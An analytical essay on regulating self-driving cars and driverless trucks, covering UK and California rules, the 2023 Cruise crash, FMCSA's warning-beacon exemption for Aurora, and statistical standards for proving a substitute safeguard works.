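Most of this isn't in force yet. The government can't authorise any cars until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and it was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. Until the government authorises a car, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so nobody has the immunity. A driver who assumes they have it because an advertisement called the car "self-driving" could be prosecuted. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use that term to sell cars that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving.

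A permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses has been in force since 15 May 2026, but without its civil penalties (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used the ordinary rules for private hire cars instead. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible even while the software drives. The driver can therefore still be blamed for software that somebody else chose.

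The government can't issue a permit for a driverless service in London until the city's transport authority consents. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should get the power to license these services itself, as it does taxis.

### Police notices in California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Miami Herald that new rules would "address the gap".

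Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might hurt someone. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV will then investigate and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't fix the problem.

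The notices carry no fine, which disappointed critics, according to the car news site Wheelfront. But an investigation suits software better than a ticket does, because the same fault may affect every car and the DMV needs to know whether the company has fixed it. The DMV depends on the company to forward complaints about itself, so it would be safer for the police to send the DMV a copy.

California has also made companies responsible for some of what a driver does in an emergency. A firefighter can tell a driver to move, but an empty car can receive that instruction only if the company has set up a way to do so. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area, companies must direct their cars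 to leave within two minutes of getting the message.

The new rules let the DMV limit the number of cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and that the DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Earlier corrections and restrictions hadn't solved the problem, so the DMV required Waymo to show that its cars could handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they returned to freeways. The ban kept the cars off the roads where they had caused the problem but allowed them to continue driving on city streets.

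### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

After a crash, a driver must normally stop, help anyone who is injured and report what happened. A victim still needs all of this when nobody is in the car, so the company has to arrange it in advance.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She was badly hurt but survived.

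Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. But if a pedestrian has been hit, most people would first get out to see where that person is. For a driverless car, the duty to stop should therefore mean staying still until its sensors or a person can confirm that nobody is under the car or in its way.

Cruise also failed to report the crash properly. The DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had meant to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it in some meetings. The employees never mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 people at Cruise already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA.

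The woman had already been injured, but an honest report could still protect other people. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars because any of them might have made the same mistake.

Cruise eventually paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. The DMV suspended them three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later, though it also blamed costs and competition.

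### When a fine is too small

The Cruise fines illustrate a common objection to punishing companies, which is that they can treat a fine as a business expense. The smallest fine that makes it unprofitable to break a rule is roughly:

*fine needed = money saved ÷ chance of getting caught*

If skipping a safety test saves $5 million and the company has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than $25 million. With a $10 million fine, breaking the rule would cost the company only $2 million on average.

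The threat of losing a permit is a stronger deterrent. If a suspension would cost the same company $100 million in lost business, a 20% chance of suspension has an expected cost of $20 million, four times what the company would save by skipping the test. But regulators may hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people use, and the company will know that. Smaller restrictions are easier to impose, so companies have more reason to take them seriously.

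Compulsory insurance must also stay, because fines and suspensions don't pay the victim's hospital bills. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a 2018 British law confirmed insurers' role in compensating people hurt in accidents with automated vehicles. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to find the software error. Payment is less certain where the law is unsettled, as with the malpractice cover for Utah's AI prescriptions.

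Insurance can also encourage safety if dangerous software costs more to insure. But insurers have little experience pricing such software, and a rich company may simply pay the higher premium.

Another objection is that penalties on companies are too diffuse. Shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who skipped the test may already have collected a bonus and left. Naming the individuals responsible helps. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace.

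British finance has the best-developed version of this idea. Since 2016, each senior bank manager has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to show that the manager intended any harm, so the test resembles the one Ayres and Balkin want for AI.

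In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its IT supplier properly. A manager who buys an AI system could likewise be responsible for overseeing its supplier, even without having written any of the code.

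Such fines are rare, and it is hard to tell how much the threat of them helps. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the companies surveyed said the rules had improved people's behaviour, but companies have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives named individuals a narrower role. The government may require a company to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives the authorities. The government can also make the company produce current or former staff for questioning, even if they live abroad. These powers would have been useful in the Cruise case, where many people knew about the dragging but nobody made sure the regulators were told.

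Putting an AI agent in charge of safety can help a team of agents work more safely, but a regulator can't question that agent under oath or fine it, so a person still has to answer for the team. Companies may nominate somebody junior to take the blame, but the person responsible needs real authority. If a regulator can fine a manager because robotaxis keep driving into construction zones, the manager must be able to take them off the road even when the sales department objects.

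## Proving that a substitute works, and removing the old safeguard

A company that wants to drop a safeguard usually offers a substitute, and somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. One unusually well-documented American decision, about the warning triangles that truck drivers put out after a breakdown, took more than three years.

A truck driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason except traffic must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a two-way road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet in front, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the furthest at 200 feet. If a bend or the top of a hill hides the truck, the driver must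 put a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction to warn other drivers before they can see the truck.

Warning triangles protect people in other vehicles, who may die if they hit the back of a parked truck. These people need the warning just as much when the truck has no driver, but nobody is there to put the triangles out. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule requiring the triangles a de facto ban on driverless trucking.

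Waymo and Aurora, which had both been developing driverless trucks, wanted to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. In March 2023, the trucking regulator, FMCSA, asked the public to comment on their request.

### The test and the two studies

FMCSA may exempt a company from a rule only if operating under the exemption is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. This test is called *equivalent safety*. The company must supply evidence that it meets the test, but doesn't have to prove it with certainty.

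FMCSA compared warning beacons with warning triangles, rather than the overall safety of driverless trucks with that of human-driven ones. Aurora therefore couldn't make up for a worse warning by arguing that its trucks drive more safely. This protects approaching motorists, since a truck's safe driving doesn't help someone who comes round a bend after it has stopped.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes two studies that the companies submitted. In the first, Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 people on a track, half in daylight and half at night. The participants came across a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead and just after a bend, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed it and responded. Participants preferred the beacons overall, but among those who said which device was better for signalling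 a stopped truck, eight out of ten chose triangles.

Aurora ran the second study on Interstate 45 in Texas. It parked a truck on the shoulder and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted, for example by moving over. The drivers didn't know about the study, so they behaved more naturally than people on a test track. Aurora used beacons for eight minutes, then triangles for eight, on a straight stretch, on two bends and beyond the top of a hill, by day and by night. Similar shares of drivers reacted to each device.

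### Why FMCSA refused

FMCSA turned the companies down in December 2024. Its best objection was that neither study had included a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles. Drivers may slow down or move over simply because they see something as large as a truck. If so, beacons and triangles would produce the same result even if neither helped.

FMCSA also worried about bends. In daylight on the test track, all 12 drivers in the triangle group noticed the truck after the bend, compared with 9 of the 12 in the beacon group. FMCSA called this significantly worse, which is too strong. If the devices were equally good and three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck anyway, all three would end up in the beacon group by chance about 11% of the time.

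Aurora's results were just as hard to interpret. Beacons got slightly more reactions overall but fewer in five of the eight combinations of place and time of day. Eight coin tosses produce at least five heads 36% of the time, so those five results are only weak evidence against the beacons. But a study this small could have missed a real disadvantage. If 95% of drivers notice a truck with either device, researchers need about 235 drivers per device to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than five percentage points.

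The request had problems beyond the statistics. The companies wanted permission to use any similarly effective arrangement of lights, but didn't say who would judge whether an arrangement qualified. They wanted the permission to cover the whole industry nationwide, after tests in two places. People had apparently switched on the lights in both studies, so there was no evidence that an automated driving system would do so in time. No one had tested the lights with a trailer taller than the cab or with a truck lying on its side.

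Drivers now have to walk along the road to put out warning triangles, and the companies cited sparing them that walk as a safety benefit. FMCSA agreed that this benefit was promising, but pointed out that the companies had requested the exemption for trucks with nobody aboard. The companies could have replied that without an exemption, somebody would have to be aboard to put out the triangles.

#### Nobody had measured the triangles

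The companies also had to match a level of safety that nobody knew. FMCSA's *Warning Devices for Stopped CMVs* says that the agency has never run an experiment on warning devices, that other research has been inconsistent, and that the agency therefore has no baseline for judging a substitute. The most direct experiment, leaving some trucks unmarked and counting the crashes, would be unethical.

A safer experiment is possible. FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a planned study in which 256 people will drive on a closed course while equipment records where they look, where their cars are and how they use the controls. According to FMCSA's project page, the study will compare trucks with and without warning devices, which the earlier two studies did not do. But in December 2025 the agency was still seeking approval to collect the data.

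Many old safeguards probably have this problem, because regulators adopted them on common sense and had no reason to measure them until somebody wanted to replace them. Holding a substitute to a standard that the original has never met would be unfair, but triangles may still work despite the lack of evidence. A regulator that expects AI to take over a job could measure the existing safeguards before the first application arrives.

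### From a three-month waiver to a five-year exemption

Aurora sued FMCSA in January 2025. The agency granted it a waiver that October, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. A waiver can last no more than three months and doesn't require public comment, because Congress meant waivers for unique events. FMCSA renewed this one three times, extending it to a year.

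*U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the exemption that replaced it on 7 October 2026. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and doesn't need a person to take over.

| | Waiver, October 2025 | Exemption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, renewable | Five years |
| Public comment first | No | Yes |
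| Who may use it | Aurora, and others that certify in writing that they meet the conditions | Aurora, and others that notify FMCSA and show that they meet the conditions |
| Where | Mainly interstates, plus other roads on which the company has validated its system | Only where the company has validated its system |
| Cargo | No passengers, hazardous materials, tankers, or double or triple trailers | No passengers or hazardous materials |
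| Beacons | Amber, at least 100 inches up, with backup power | Amber, at set points on the cab, with backup power |
| Latest time to switch on | Ten minutes after stopping | Five minutes after stopping |
| Reports | Crashes within five days; a report at the end of each term | Certain crashes within five days; a report every year |

These conditions address some of FMCSA's earlier objections. For example, companies can no longer choose their own arrangement of lights, and a single power failure should not turn off the beacons. The time limit is odd, though, because the companies had argued that beacons come on immediately, whereas a driver may take ten minutes to set out triangles. An immediate warning helps people who pass in those first minutes, and FMCSA could have ensured it by requiring the lights to come on within seconds.

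The evidence had changed less than the conditions. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) lists the same two studies from 2022 among the materials Aurora submitted with its new application. Aurora added its record from the first three months of the waiver, when 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles. Their beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours with no malfunctions, and nobody crashed into a stopped truck. Cruz reports that FMCSA considered the studies, test data and new conditions together enough to meet the test.

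### What truck drivers object to

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, opposed the exemption. FMCSA received 364 comments, many of them from drivers who agreed with OOIDA. Driverless trucks threaten these drivers' jobs, and Land Line is OOIDA's magazine, so the drivers' objections and the magazine's reporting may be biased. But truck drivers also have more experience than most people of being stranded at the roadside.

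One of them, Michael Eaton, argued that triangles work because of their distance from the truck. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 103 feet a second, so a triangle 200 feet behind the truck gives the car's driver about two more seconds, and one 500 feet behind gives almost five. A beacon is on the cab, in front of a trailer that is often 53 feet long. On a straight road this may not matter, because a bright light high on the cab is visible from far away. But on a sharp bend the beacon is hidden until the truck is nearly in view, and the company can't move it.

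OOIDA's other main objection is that beacons need electricity. A truck often stops because something has failed, and the same failure could put out its lights. Backup power makes this less likely, but a fire or a bad crash could still destroy both the main and backup power. Triangles don't need power, so they would still work.

There is also a strong argument against triangles. In Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026), the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators calls them antiquated and says that walking along a busy road to place them may be more dangerous than the stopped truck. Aurora adds that triangles blow away or fall over. If this is right, drivers of ordinary trucks should be allowed to use beacons too, as Aurora has suggested.

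Flashing amber lights are also familiar. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) compares them to the lights on emergency and construction vehicles. Some commenters on the first application saw this familiarity as a drawback, because drivers who see such lights everywhere may stop paying attention to them.

The exemption seems a reasonable risk on straight roads. The risk is greater at bends, where Aurora could do more than add lights. Its software could avoid stopping the truck just past a bend if it can still move. The company could also send warnings through navigation apps, which would alert drivers before they round the bend, but only those who use the apps.

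### How much evidence is enough

Aurora's ten hours without a crash sound reassuring, but they are very weak evidence. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is large:

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a perfect record would have less than a 5% chance. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule works for hours or miles instead of trials.

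| Record without a failure | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 12 drivers who all notice a truck with triangles | About 22% miss it (the exact figure; 3 ÷ 12 gives 25%) |
| 250 prescription renewals with no dangerous mistake | 1.2% |
| 10 hours of flashing beacons with no crash | 0.3 crashes an hour |
| 275 million miles with no death | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |

Ten hours of data can therefore show only that stopped Aurora trucks are probably hit no more than about once every three hours. Roads would be unusable if ordinary trucks crashed anywhere near that often.

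The last row of the table comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no more dangerous than that, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were safer than human drivers.

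The growth of Waymo's fleet is weakening the 2016 argument that nobody could prove automated cars safe by driving them. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even with no deaths, that distance would have ruled out only death rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. But at their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's Californian cars alone would cover 275 million miles in about two years.

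It isn't always obvious which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and somebody died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which some of the drivers did nothing wrong, so leaving this crash out would make the comparison unfair to human drivers.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare injury rates. RAND calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles by its cars with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury. In Waymo's later figures, for the 127 million miles, the reduction was about 90%.

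A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and Waymo would probably still be ahead after correcting for a fairly large bias in the comparison. That is good evidence for letting its cars drive without a person at the wheel. It is much weaker evidence about Tesla's or Zoox's cars, which use different software, or about trucks. Aurora's 500,000 miles are less than 1/500 of what RAND's calculation requires.

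Software updates also complicate the count. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again at zero miles. No company could prove its software safe on that basis, so it seems fair to count old miles when an update is small. After a large change, such as driving on freeways for the first time, the company should collect new evidence for the part that changed.

Good driving also doesn't show that every substitute works. A robotaxi company might have an excellent injury record and still have no good way for a passenger to ask the car to stop. Each safeguard needs evidence about the failure it is meant to catch. Where accidents are rare, that usually means measuring something more common that leads to them. The two beacon studies tried to do this by counting how many drivers noticed the truck or moved over.

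### Who gets to decide

FMCSA handles exemptions from the triangle rule, which applies to whoever operates the truck. NHTSA decides on exemptions from the rules about how a vehicle is built. The two agencies have several ways to waive an old safeguard, and these require very different amounts of proof.

| Route | Who decides | What the company must show | Public comment | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
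| Rule change | The regulator | Nothing, but the regulator must justify the change | Yes | Until the next change |
| Exemption from a trucking rule | FMCSA | That safety is likely to be at least equal | Yes | Up to five years, renewable |
| Exemption from a vehicle standard | NHTSA | One of several legal grounds, such as equal overall safety | Yes | Usually two years, for a limited number of vehicles |
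| Waiver of a trucking rule | FMCSA | That safety is likely to be at least equal and the waiver is in the public interest | Not required | Up to three months |
| Self-certification | The manufacturer | Nothing before it sells the vehicle | No | Until the regulator successfully challenges it |

**Rule changes** treat every company alike and let everyone comment, so they are the best way to remove a safeguard that has clearly lost its purpose, such as the gear display. But they are slow, as NHTSA's proposals on vehicle standards show. FMCSA has been working on rules for automated trucks for years. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department's September 2026 strategy includes plans for such rules, along with freight corridors that cross state lines. A permanent rule on warning devices could eventually replace Aurora's exemption.

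Exemptions let a regulator try a change on a small scale first. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, along with a promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". Regulators should be able to tighten an exemption's conditions as well as loosen them, since the technology may turn out to have new faults.

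One legal ground for exempting a vehicle from a safety standard is that it is as safe overall as a vehicle that meets every standard. This test is looser than the one FMCSA applied to beacons, because a gain in one kind of safety can offset a loss in another. A robotaxi that protects its passengers better in a crash but is harder for cyclists to see could pass, even though cyclists would be less safe and would have had no say beyond a public comment period. A regulator that uses this test should therefore assess the effect on each group separately.

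Waivers suit a short trial, and Aurora's first three months produced information that FMCSA didn't have. The renewals are harder to justify, because a year is long enough to ask the public for comment. Two companies were already using the beacons by the time anybody could comment on them again.

**Self-certification** requires the least proof beforehand. American carmakers certify that a car meets the standards and can then sell it without a regulator's approval, though NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. This works reasonably well when a standard is clear and the manufacturer only has to test against it, but less well when the manufacturer also has to decide whether the standard applies.

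Tesla made that decision for its Cybercab. NHTSA began auditing the certification in September 2026, but there is no public result yet. An earlier case suggests the limits of such decisions. In 2016, NHTSA told Google that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" under some of its standards. But the brake standard required a foot-operated control, and NHTSA said it could not remove that requirement through interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule.

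Zoox had also tried to certify its own robotaxi. NHTSA began questioning this in 2023 and closed the matter in August 2025, when it gave Zoox a limited exemption for demonstrations. Tesla's car already shares the road with pedestrians in Austin, although its legal status is unsettled. If Tesla also gets an exemption, other companies may conclude that it is quicker to start operating before applying for one.

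### Who gets to see the data

All of these decisions need data, and companies have most of it. AV STEP, the voluntary reporting programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 and later abandoned, would have made some of it public.

Like the National Safety Council, OOIDA wants reporting to be compulsory. In Land Line's *Hundreds of truckers speak out against driverless truck exemption* (2026), OOIDA complains that voluntary reporting leaves the public "in the dark". It also opposes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would make companies write a *safety case* arguing that their vehicle is safe enough. OOIDA says that nobody in government would have to check these documents, and that companies might never have to hand them over.

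Exemptions can solve part of this problem, because a company that wants one has to accept its reporting requirements. Aurora had to report where and why its trucks stopped, how long the beacons flashed and whether the beacons failed. But FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) lets companies mark nonpublic information as confidential, and FMCSA then withholds as much of it as the law allows. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but the number of times a truck stopped just after a bend is hardly one. Seeing that number would let OOIDA's members check their main objection.

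### Removing the safeguard in stages

When a company gets permission to remove a safeguard, it is usually better to start where the evidence for the substitute is strongest or a mistake would do the least harm, rather than everywhere at once. For beacons, that means straight interstates in good weather.

The size of each stage matters too. Aurora had 109 trucks in April 2026, expected more than 200 by the end of the year, and hopes to have thousands within five years. The conditions Cruz lists don't limit the number of trucks. A fault in the beacons would matter far more with 5,000 trucks than with 34, so FMCSA could have let the fleet grow in steps, each depending on the results of the one before.

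Safeguards against the same failure should be removed one at a time, with enough time in between to see the effect of each removal. Uber had already switched off the factory-installed automatic emergency braking in its test cars when it removed the second employee, so neither safeguard was in place when the driver looked away.

#### Keep the old check for a random sample

It helps to keep the old safeguard in a random share of cases. In the emergency department whose AI misses 30 emergencies in every 10,000 patients, a doctor's later check would catch half of those misses. If the hospital sees 10,000 patients a month and keeps the check for only a random tenth of them, it will uncover about 1.5 missed emergencies a month, or 18 a year.

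If the AI gets worse and its misses double, the checks should uncover about 36 a year. The hospital could therefore decide in advance to bring back the full check if they uncover 26 or more within a year. That would happen by chance in about one year in 20 if nothing had changed, and about 96% of the time if the AI's misses had doubled.

Patients could die during a year-long wait. A larger sample would give an earlier warning but save less of the doctors' time. The right balance depends on how much harm each missed case does, so the hospital should probably start with half of the patients and reduce the share as the results come in.

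#### Measure what happens to the affected parties

Companies naturally measure what affects them, such as whether the equipment worked. Aurora's reports under the waiver covered beacon malfunctions and power problems, but FMCSA didn't ask how passing drivers reacted, even though the rule protects those drivers.

Aurora could find out whether drivers move over later on bends than on straight roads. During its study in Texas, the sensors on the parked truck recorded more than 7,000 vehicles in just over two hours. At that rate, about 33,000 vehicles would pass in the ten hours that its beacons flashed under the first waiver. Ten hours is far too short to learn anything from crashes, but 33,000 vehicles are enough for this comparison. FMCSA could require this information in the yearly reports, and it would cost Aurora little if its trucks' sensors still work when the trucks are parked.

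Other people affected by the change are easier to overlook because the original safeguard wasn't designed to protect them. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that NHTSA has warned about driverless vehicles interfering with emergency operations. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in the robotaxi's crash reports, so cities should record such delays as well.

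#### Decide in advance what would bring it back

The waiver told companies to notify FMCSA within five days of concluding that beacons were probably no longer as safe as the original rule. FMCSA could also end the waiver for a company if safety got worse. Both are good ideas, but neither had a numerical threshold. Without a baseline crash rate for triangles, a company could have several crashes and honestly believe it would have had as many with triangles.

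A number is easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will hurt. Once a company has built thousands of trucks, it will have a strong incentive to blame each crash on something else, and a regulator may hesitate to stop so many deliveries. California suspended Cruise's permits only after one of its taxis had dragged a woman along the street. FMCSA could have decided in advance, for example, that if drivers on bends move over much later for beacons than for triangles, trucks may not use roads with such bends until the company has solved the problem.

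The trigger should also come with a planned response that the company is able to carry out. A hospital can bring back a second check only if it still has doctors with the time and practice to do it. Driverless trucks have nobody aboard to put out triangles, so a company would need crews along its routes who could reach a stopped truck quickly, and it would be wise to arrange them while the fleet is small. These crews would be useful even if the beacons work well, because a truck that has rolled over or lost all its power needs triangles as soon as possible.
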